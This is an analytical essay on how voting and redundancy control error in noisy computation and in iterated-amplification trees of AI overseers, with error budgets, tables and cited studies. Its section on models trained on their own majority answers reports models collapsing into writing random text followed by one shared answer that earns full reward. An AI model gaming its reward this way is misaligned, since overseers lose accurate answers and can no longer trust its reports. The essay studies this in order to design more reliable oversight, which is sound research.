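*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies procedures that compute one yes-or-no answer from N yes-or-no inputs. A procedure can learn about the inputs only by querying them one at a time. Each reply is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, even when the procedure queries the same input again. The cost is the number of queries. Processing the replies adds nothing to the cost and never introduces errors.

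If R exact queries are enough to answer a question, majority voting can answer it with order R log R noisy ones. Feige and colleagues showed that among questions that take N exact queries, some require the full logarithmic factor and others require none of it.

Computing parity requires all the extra queries. For example, suppose a light starts off and each of a thousand people either presses its switch once or doesn't. The light ends up on if the number of presses is odd, so a mistake about any one person reverses the answer. If each query has an error rate of ε = 0.1 and the tolerance for the final answer is 1%, voting on each person must continue until one answer leads by 6 votes, which takes 7.5 queries on average. For a million people, the required lead is 9 and the average is 11.25 queries per person.

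The contract is an example of OR, where the answer is yes if at least one input is yes. A false alarm about any of the thousand clauses would turn a correct "no" into a "yes", so false alarms have to be very rare. Missing an illegal clause matters only if the procedure finds no other, so a 1% chance of missing any particular one is acceptable. The procedure can therefore clear a clause once "legal" leads by 3 but condemn it only when "illegal" leads by 6. By the gambler's-ruin formula, this rule misses an illegal clause 0.14% of the time and raises a false alarm somewhere among a thousand legal clauses 0.19% of the time. The procedure clears almost every legal clause at the lower lead, so a legal clause takes 3.75 queries on average. With a million clauses, the lead needed to condemn a clause rises to 9, but the average remains 3.75. AND works the same way with yes and no exchanged.

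Questions of the form "are at least K of the N inputs yes?" lie between these extremes. Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, completed earlier work on their exact cost. When the tolerance η is small and K is at most (N + 1)/2, the average number of queries is about

N ln(K/η) / ((1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

For OR, K is 1 and N drops out of the logarithm. At ε = 0.1 and η = 1%, the formula gives 2.6 queries per input for OR and 6.2 for a majority of a thousand inputs. These are worst-case figures, and majority needs many queries only when the result is close. If 700 of the 1,000 inputs are yes, querying every input once returns about 660 yeses, give or take 10, which is enough to show that the majority is yes.

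The saving for OR depends on choosing later queries based on earlier replies. Goyal and Saks (2010), in *Rounds vs. Queries Tradeoff in Noisy Computation*, proved that OR also takes order N log N queries if they are all made at once. Their procedure queries every input a few times, drops those with mostly negative replies, and can then query the rest many more times because few are left. Keeping the total proportional to N takes about log* N rounds, where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm to bring N to 1 or below. For a billion inputs and base-2 logarithms this is 5, so the extra waiting is modest.

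### What makes a question expensive

Each subquestion in a tree has to be solved rather than looked up. Ben-David, Göös and colleagues (2020) study this case in *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?*. In their setting, an outer question combines the answers to N inner problems, and a randomised procedure solves each inner problem with some chance of error. If the outer question is an OR, the extra work per inner problem never has to grow with N. If it is parity or majority, the full logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some inner problems.

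Ben-David and colleagues also describe an inner problem that doesn't require the extra factor, whatever the outer question is. A long list has marks on a quarter of its entries, either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the problem is to find which half. A procedure that looks at random entries finds a mark after four looks on average, and then the answer is certain. Some subquestions in a tree also have answers that are certain once found, such as a factor of a large number or a passage that a document is supposed to contain. If a program can check the answer, the scheme can keep asking until an answer passes, without a vote.

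Parity and OR differ in how many inputs would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, this number is always N. Its average over all possible sets of inputs is called the function's total influence, I. In June 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no function takes at least order I log I noisy queries, which they had conjectured the year before. This was the first lower bound to cover all such functions, apart from the obvious one that a function needs at least as many noisy queries as exact ones.

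The bound would be false if it used the maximum count instead of the average. For OR, the count reaches its maximum of N when all inputs are no, because changing any one of them to yes changes the answer. When exactly one input is yes, only changing that input changes the answer, and when two or more are yes, changing a single input has no effect. Nearly all possible sets of inputs have at least two yeses, so the average, I, is almost zero for OR.

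Yet the average can be too lenient. For a majority of a thousand inputs, I is only about 25, because most sets of inputs aren't close to a tie, although the worst case still takes order N log N queries. A stronger theorem in the same paper deals with this by looking at a selected group of cases. Suppose that each case in the group has at least d inputs that would, if flipped alone, turn it into another case in the group with the opposite answer. The function then takes at least order d log d queries. For majority, the near-ties form such a group with d of about N/2. For OR, d is never more than 1. So what makes a question expensive is a large family of neighbouring cases that are all finely balanced on many inputs at once. (The theorem is not tight for every function, and some take far more queries than it requires.)

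Finding out whether any three points in a network are all linked to one another doesn't require the logarithmic factor, because one such triangle settles the question. Finding out whether the whole network is connected requires the full factor, as Gu and colleagues proved in 2025, because the answer can depend on any of a great many links.

### Where to spend the votes

A planner can use the same idea in a tree with shared voting by varying the number of votes by level. There are b^h nodes at distance h from the root, and each gets k_h votes. By the Chernoff bound, the node error at that level is roughly e^(−c·k_h), where c = ½ ln(1/(4ε(1 − ε))).

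Let m, the survival probability, be the chance that a wrong subanswer makes the voted answer above it wrong. It is below 1 if overseers catch some errors or don't need every subanswer. If errors act singly, one at distance h reaches the root with probability m^h. The planner wants the smallest number of calls, Σ b^h k_h, that satisfies

Σ b^h m^h e^(−c·k_h) = η.

The method of Lagrange multipliers says that at the optimum, an extra call must reduce the root error equally wherever the planner spends it. For some constant λ and every h,

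b^h = λ c b^h m^h e^(−c·k_h).

The number of nodes, b^h, cancels. So m^h e^(−c·k_h) is the same at every level, and the constraint makes it equal to η/N.

When any error makes the root's answer wrong, m is 1 and all nodes should get the same number of votes, because an extra vote adds one call and protects one node anywhere in the tree. An extra vote at each of a billion bottom nodes adds a billion calls, but it also protects a billion nodes.

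For smaller m, solving for k_h gives

k_h = (ln(N/η) − h ln(1/m)) / c,

so the votes should thin out towards the bottom. The bottom level matters most for the total because it has most of the nodes. Since N is about b^L/(b − 1), a bottom node needs

(ln(b/((b − 1)η)) + (L − 1) ln(bm)) / c

votes. This grows with depth only if bm is greater than 1, and then by ln(bm)/c votes per level. The product bm is the average number of subanswers at a node that could each, if wrong, spoil the answer. It resembles the total influence of a single node, except that it averages over the questions that actually arise and leaves out errors that the overseers catch.

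The ten-level tree with ε = 0.1 and η = 1% needs 45 votes per node if every error is fatal. If only one wrong subanswer in five spoils the answer above it, the permitted node error is 5⁹ (about two million) times higher at the bottom level than at the root. Seventeen votes per node are then enough at the bottom level, and the total number of calls falls by 61%. The table gives exact results for other values of m, with 45 votes at the root in every row.

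| Survival probability m | bm | Votes at a bottom node | Average votes per node | Extra bottom votes per added level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 33 | 33.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |

Feige and colleagues describe a borderline scheme, with bm = 1, and compare it to the American basketball championship. To find the best of N teams, each pair plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. A wrong result matters only in the best team's matches. Two earlier matches feed into each of these, and the best team played in only one of them, so b is 2 and m is 1/2. The tournament takes fewer than 3N games. If the better team wins each game 90% of the time, the best team fails to win the tournament at most about 14% of the time, for any N. Playing more games in every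 round lowers this figure by a factor that doesn't depend on N.

The last row of the table is too optimistic to rely on. With one call per bottom node and ε = 0.1, a node on the level above gets an average of one wrong subanswer out of ten, and about a quarter of the time it gets two or more. Overseers who would notice one wrong subanswer may not catch two that support each other.

A planner could measure m by planting wrong subanswers and checking how often the voted answer changes. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as the errors that win votes, because obvious errors are caught more easily and would make m look too small. Any mistake in m compounds over the levels. If the planner uses the allocation for m = 0.2 and the true value is 0.3, the bound on the root error rises from 0.6% to 24%. Unless there is good evidence that errors die out, it is safer to plan for m = 1 and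 treat any lower survival probability as a margin of safety.

### When combining can also fail

In the query model only the inputs are noisy, but in a tree of overseers every combining step can fail too, so the saving for OR applies in full only where the combining rule is simple enough for a program to carry out. For the contract, overseers can judge individual clauses while a program applies the lopsided rule, chooses which clauses to ask about again, and answers yes if it rejects any clause. If an overseer instead weighs ten considerations against one another, nobody can say beforehand which of them the answer will depend on, and the combining step needs votes of its own.

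In von Neumann's networks of majority components, voting is useless if the components themselves fail too often. Let a be the probability that each of a component's three inputs is wrong, and ε the probability that the component itself fails. Evans and Schulman (2003) recount von Neumann's observation in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*: if ε is 1/6 or more, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below 1/2.

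The figure of 1/6 comes from inputs that are barely better than chance. If a = 1/2 − s for a small margin s, a faultless majority of three would increase the margin to 1.5s. The component's own noise multiplies that by 1 − 2ε, so the margin grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) > 1, which requires ε < 1/6.

The effect of the threshold becomes clear over many layers. Suppose layers of such components only pass on a single yes or no, with each component reading three independent copies from the layer below. At ε = 0.1, the error rises from 10% in the first layer to 14.6% and stays there. At ε = 0.2, it reaches 42% in the tenth layer and continues towards 50%.

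Von Neumann suspected that no other arrangement of three-input components could do better. Hajek and Weller proved this in 1991 for networks in which each output feeds only one further component. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to components with any odd number k of inputs. Such networks can compute every yes-or-no function reliably if, and only if, ε is below

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)).

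This threshold is 1/6 for three inputs, 23% for five and 34% for fifteen. "Reliably" here means only that the output is right more often than wrong by some fixed margin. The last component still errs with probability ε, however good the rest of the network is. For networks that reuse outputs, as shared voting does, the proven limit is looser, at 21% for three inputs. In *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020) know of no type of component for which reuse changes the threshold.

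If the noise is low enough, the extra cost may be small. Older results showed that increasing the number of components by a logarithmic factor is always enough, and that some functions require it. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) shows that a constant factor suffices for almost all functions. This result is of limited help for amplification, because "almost all" refers to functions picked at random, which follow no pattern that an overseer could use to split them into a manageable tree.

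In a tree of overseers, these thresholds apply if a fallible model reads all k answers and reports the majority, but not if a program counts them. Making a different step error-free does not necessarily remove the threshold. Shutty and colleagues analysed networks in which parity components never fail and AND components fail with probability ε. The threshold is still 1/6, because a single wrong input always makes the parity wrong, so the parity components can't correct errors.

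Even when answers are free-form, a program should count the votes. The scheme can take one copy's answer as a candidate and, for each of the other answers, ask a separate judge whether it agrees with the candidate. The program counts the yes-or-no verdicts, and if most are negative, the scheme tries another candidate. A mistaken judge then spoils one vote instead of the whole node. If copies and judges each err 0.5% of the time, independently, a vote is wrong about 1% of the time. At that error rate, the ten-level tree needs 15 votes per node instead of 11, which makes about 30 calls per node including the judges.

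## What distillation does to the bill, and what the budget allows

Nested votes of three raise the number of overseer calls in a ten-level tree from 1.1 billion to 61 trillion, because each copy needs its own complete subtree. Training removes the need for these subtrees because, in every round of iterated amplification, the trained model X answers the subquestions directly. The scheme therefore expands only one level of the tree at a time.

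OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses defending a computer network as an example. The first round might deal only with whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and later rounds build up to defending all the servers and routers.

### The price of one training target

With ten subquestions, a training target takes 11 calls without voting, one to the overseer and ten to X. A vote among three such groups takes 33 calls in every round. Voting therefore multiplies the number of calls by 3 at any depth, compared with 55,000 for nested votes of three in the full ten-level tree.

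Suppose the scheme needs ten million targets over all its rounds. Producing them with three votes each takes 330 million calls, less than a third of what the full tree takes to answer a single question without voting. Each new level needs its own targets, so the number of calls still grows with depth, but in proportion to L instead of exponentially.

Training also lets the copies split a question differently with little or no increase in calls. If three overseers agree on ten subquestions and get three answers from X to each, they use 3 + 30 = 33 calls. If each overseer instead asks X ten questions of their own, the total is still 3 × 11 = 33. In the full ten-level tree, by contrast, keeping just two splits at every node multiplies the calls by nearly 500.

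### Redundancy and missing understanding

Joe Collman made the same point about efficiency in an online exchange with John Wentworth about HCH. Wentworth had argued that large organisations fail because there are few neat ways to split a problem and it is hard to judge specialised work without knowing the field. Collman replied that if the person in charge is capable and cautious, these difficulties make HCH inefficient but not wrong. He said HCH could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness, with many groups trying different approaches and criticising each other's work.

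He found it more plausible that this much redundancy would make a trained system uncompetitive. But he noted that redundancy only has to multiply the human training time by a constant, because distillation keeps it from growing exponentially. If 99% of the work goes into robustness, a target takes about 1,100 calls instead of 11, at any depth.

Collman conceded that distillation has problems of its own and that the elaborate structures he had in mind for HCH are too large for iterated amplification. He would have HCH pass a hard question unaltered to something like a scientific community, which would then begin to split it. One round of training has room for one overseer and a few calls to X, or a modest multiple of that. He therefore thought the case for iterated amplification was harder to make than the case for HCH.

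Wentworth answered that the problem involves capability as well as efficiency. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who else could, so adding advisers doesn't help. Likewise, if the person at the top fails to convey what they want, nobody below can correct the mistake. Collman suggested asking about possible misunderstandings at every step. Wentworth replied that we learn little from watching the scheme at work unless we already know which questions should have been asked. They roughly agreed that the crux was whether a carefully chosen team would work out the necessary safeguards for itself, and Collman was "pretty confident" that it would.

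Collman is right about how much computation voting takes, provided that the number of votes doesn't have to grow much with depth. Wentworth's objection concerns errors that no number of votes can remove. If every copy of the overseer lacks the same piece of knowledge, the questions that depend on it are misleading for all of them, and 1,100 calls give the same wrong answer as 11.

### Errors that training adds

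X doesn't reproduce the voted answers perfectly. Let ε_D, the training error, be the probability that X answers a question wrongly although the vote would have answered it correctly. Let y again be the probability that one team's answer is wrong. A vote among three teams fails with probability at most 3y² if they err independently, so X is wrong with probability at most 3y² + ε_D. In the next round, a team relies on b of X's answers and on one overseer, so its own failure probability is at most

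ε + b(3y² + ε_D) = (ε + bε_D) + 3by².

This is the recursion for nested voting with ε + bε_D in place of ε. The error therefore stays bounded at any depth if

ε + bε_D ≤ 1/(12b).

The training error rate ε_D is multiplied by b because each team reads b answers from X. For ten subquestions, the right-hand side is 0.83%. If the overseer has ε = 0.5%, that leaves 0.33% for training errors, so ε_D must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or one answer in 3,000.

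At ε_D = 0.02%, a team's failure probability settles at 1%. The voted targets are wrong 0.03% of the time, and X is wrong 0.05% of the time. At ε_D = 0.1%, the scheme works with a few levels but fails abruptly as more are added. If any error spoils the answer, the vote is wrong 0.25% of the time with four levels, 3% with seven, 19% with eight and 96% with nine.

More votes leave more room for training errors. The table gives the largest permitted ε_D for ten subquestions and ε = 0.5%.

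| Teams per vote | Calls per target | Largest ε_D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 55 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 77 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 165 | 1.3% |

Going from three teams to five allows ten times the training error for 67% more calls, which is by far the best tradeoff in the table. Adding the two teams may well be easier than training X to be right 99.97% of the time.

X's error rate can never fall below ε_D, so the final answer to an important question should come from a fresh vote among teams. With y at 1%, a vote among five teams uses 55 calls and is wrong about once in 100,000 times, compared with once in 2,000 for X alone.

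ε_D is much easier to measure than the share of misleading questions, because we can compare X with the vote on questions outside X's training data without knowing the answers. If X makes no training errors on 10,000 such questions, ε_D is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and the test takes 330,000 calls per round. The vote will be wrong on a few of these questions, but taking more votes where X disagrees can settle which was right. The test questions have to resemble those that overseers will ask in the next round, which may differ from the ones X was trained on.

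Christiano and colleagues worked with far larger training errors in their 2018 experiments. They moved to bigger problems whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. That was enough for learning to succeed because their questions split into only a few parts and X kept practising on smaller problems. But accuracy fell from level to level. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X was on their parts.

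### Three teams with one model

The recursion assumes that the three teams err independently. In a full tree with nested voting, each copy has its own subtree, but here all three teams ask the same X. If X always gives the same wrong answer to a subquestion, every team that asks it gets that answer, and the scheme behaves like shared voting with too few votes.

Suppose that in each round X becomes consistently wrong on one new question in 10,000, a third of the training error permitted above. If all teams split questions in the same way, each of these errors passes through the vote into the next round's targets, and X learns it. The share of wrong answers then grows from 0.01% in the first round to 0.11% in the second, 1.1% in the third and 11% in the fourth, however many teams vote.

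The protection that takes the least compute is to have the teams ask different subquestions. If X's errors on those subquestions are independent, a consistently wrong answer misleads only one team, and the original recursion applies again. Three splits use the same 33 calls as one, so a trained scheme should make the overseers differ as much as possible, whereas a full tree has to make them agree. The teams' answers must still be comparable, and X may be wrong about a whole topic however the teams ask about it.

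Sampling X at random makes its errors somewhat independent, though the measurements on repeated calls to one model suggest that the effect is often very small. Training three versions of X on different targets would triple the training as well as the sampling, and the three models may still share most of their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues generated targets with a running average of X's recent versions, because early experiments suggested that it made training more stable. This takes less compute than training three models and might also smooth out errors that come and go during training, but it won't remove lasting ones.

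Distillation can remove some errors without any voting. If one target in 200 is wrong at random, the right answer is still the best prediction for every question, and a model that learns from many similar questions may ignore the wrong targets. But if the overseer makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, X will learn the mistake as part of the task. Training therefore tends to remove the errors that voting would have caught, leaving mostly those that the copies share. The two-copy pilot is worth repeating after each round, since a low correlation between errors in the first round doesn't guarantee a low one in the fifth.

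### Models trained on their own majority answers

Several recent experiments have trained models on their own majority votes. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question from a language model and treated the most common one as correct. They then used reinforcement learning on 32 of the samples, rewarding those that matched it, without using any true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On the science questions of GPQA, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

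The trained model can do better than the votes it started from. With a smaller Qwen model on another competition set, single answers after training were on average over 20 points more accurate than majority votes over 16 answers before training. This is partly because the scheme repeats the vote throughout training, so the labels improve along with the model.

At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the majority answer, even when it was wrong, and so correctly received no reward. This supports Christiano's view that reinforcement learning tolerates an unreliable overseer better than imitation does, since a model trained to copy those majority answers would have had wrong targets for 63% of the questions. But the 92% overstates the quality of the rewards,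 because on the questions where the majority answer was wrong, every answer that earned a reward was also wrong.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that such gains may not last. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a similar method, using 32 samples per question. On two training sets, the method did about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the full reward because all the samples agree.

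*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains the mechanism with a proposition. Rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to other rewards that a model generates for itself, such as its confidence. In the paper's experiments, all of these methods first improved the model and later damaged it. The timing of the collapse depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched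 correctness, and engineering choices made little difference. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic count. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on five small models and six benchmarks. Three of the 30 runs collapsed completely, two of them on AIME 2025 with models that started below 1% accuracy. In a fourth, accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics questions dropped from 39.5% to 10.9%. A variant they developed, which learns more cautiously from close votes, matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of the 30 settings but also collapsed in the two AIME cases. In one of these, the samples came to agree almost perfectly while accuracy fell to zero. A close vote is a sign of chance error, but a confident wrong majority looks just like a right one.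 Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting such a majority generally requires outside information.

Iterated amplification gets outside information that these methods lack. The overseer's decisions come from people, or from a model H′ trained on people's decisions, and the overseer answers simple questions without using X. If X began to answer 0 to everything, overseers would still answer the simple questions correctly, and training on the next targets would move X back toward correct answers. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer also received true answers to basic questions about the problem, and it returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

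This makes a complete collapse less likely, but it offers little protection on hard questions, where the overseer depends on X and can't easily tell that a subanswer is wrong. Rising agreement between teams is not evidence of progress, so it would be prudent to track accuracy on a small set of hard questions with known answers, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend for deciding when to stop.

### A budget from 2018

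The experiments of Christiano and colleagues give a rough idea of how an amplification scheme divides work between people and models. They are old and used small networks on toy problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human expert. Calls to this algorithm ranged from 6,000 for evaluating expressions to 24,000 for finding shortest paths. Supervised learning on the same tasks needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Learning to split a problem took so much less data because the hard part, solving the pieces, was left to the model being trained.

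At one day per call, 24,000 human calls would take 66 person-years, compared with about 3 million for working through the ten-level tree once. If three people answer each question and the majority decides, the 66 person-years become 197. Both figures are probably too low for realistic tasks, which Christiano and colleagues expected to need many more calls than their toy problems.

Because H′ produces nearly all the targets, a scheme can vote among copies of H′ without more human calls. This corrects random errors but not systematic ones, whether H′ learned them from people or developed them because it had too few training examples. Having three people answer every question would remove occasional human errors from the data, but a fixed budget would then cover only a third as many questions. It seems better to use most human calls on new questions and repeat only a few hundred questions, which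 is enough to roughly measure how often people err and whether their errors are correlated.

The extra computation was modest. Producing a target took between 3 and 10 calls each to X and H′, and X then trained on each target about ten times before it was discarded. The two parts took about equally long, so each question required roughly twice as much computation as in supervised learning, where the targets already exist. Voting multiplies only the first part. If producing a target without a vote and training on it each take one unit, k votes take k + 1 units instead of 2. Total computation therefore rises by a factor of

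(k + 1)/2.

Three votes double the bill, five triple it, and fifteen multiply it by eight. If the scheme runs the third team only when the first two disagree, then at y = 1% a target takes 2.02 teams on average, and the bill is multiplied by about 1.5 instead of 2.

The formula depends on the 2018 balance between the computation used to produce targets and the computation used to train on them. If producing a target takes four times as much computation as training on it, three votes multiply the total by 2.6, close to the limit of 3. Sharing work between calls reduces computation. Christiano and colleagues processed the background information for a problem once and reused the result for all its questions and subquestions, which made training about ten times faster. Teams that vote on the same question could share this work too.

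These numbers of votes are not excessive by current standards. According to Shafayat and colleagues, reinforcement learning typically samples 16 to 64 answers per question anyway, so their method needs no extra sampling to get its votes. Amplification needs more calls per vote, because each vote comes from a team that makes 11 calls. Even so, three or five votes take 33 or 55 calls per target, which is within the same range, at least if each call is about as long as one of those sampled answers.

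Whether human or model calls make up most of the bill depends on their relative price. With 24,000 human calls and ten million targets, tripling the human calls adds 48,000 of them, and tripling the teams adds 220 million model calls. The human votes therefore cost more if one human call costs more than about 4,600 model calls. At a cent per model call, that is $46, less than a day's wage for a skilled person in a rich country. Voting among copies of H′ is therefore cheaper when experts spend a day on each question. If a human call takes only a minute, voting among people may be cheaper.

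### How often to vote

Christiano's condition for combining the two kinds of amplification suggests a way to decide how often a scheme should vote. Suppose each round of splitting and combining adds Δ′ to the system's capability and makes it less reliable by a factor of R′. Each round of reliability amplification makes it more reliable by a factor of R but subtracts Δ from its capability. Alternating the two can improve both if

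Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Keeping reliability constant takes log R′/log R rounds of reliability amplification for every round of capability amplification, because reliability factors multiply from round to round. Changes in capability add up, so these rounds lower capability by a total of Δ · log R′/log R, which must be less than the Δ′ gained from capability amplification.

If we measure capability in levels of the tree, Δ′ is 1. Suppose each round multiplies errors by R′ = 10, and three agents who debate each other's proposals cut failures to 0.3ε, so that R is about 3.3. Offsetting one round then takes about 1.9 debates. If each debate takes enough time from the question itself to lower capability by 0.3 levels, the scheme loses 0.57 levels per round to debate and still gains 0.43 overall. If each debate lowers capability by 0.6 levels, the scheme loses 1.15 levels to debate, for a net loss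 of 0.15 per round.

When a program counts identical answers, the teams don't have to debate and Δ is practically zero. The condition then holds whenever voting helps at all, and the only drawback is the extra calls. Voting less often might save some of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, a vote of three improves reliability by a factor of about 333, more than enough to offset the factor of 10 lost in each of two rounds. This suggests voting every second round, which would take an average of 22 calls per target instead of 33.

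But R′ isn't really constant. Every round also brings new errors from the overseer and from training, however reliable the previous answers were. Christiano acknowledged that both the human and the learning procedure limit the reliability a scheme can reach. If the scheme votes only every n rounds, the earlier recursion gives the condition

(1 + b + … + b^(n−1)) · (ε + bε_D) ≤ 1/(12bⁿ).

For n = 1 this is the previous threshold, 0.83% for ten subquestions. For n = 2, ε + bε_D must be below 0.0076%. Skipping every second vote therefore saves a third of the calls but requires an overseer and a training process that are 110 times more reliable.

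Stopping each vote early works much better than holding larger votes less often. If the third team runs only when the first two disagree, the scheme still votes in every round and keeps the threshold of 0.83%, but it takes only about 22 calls per target, down from an average of 33 when all three teams always run. Five teams voting every second round also average 33 calls, but they tolerate a combined error of only 0.11%.
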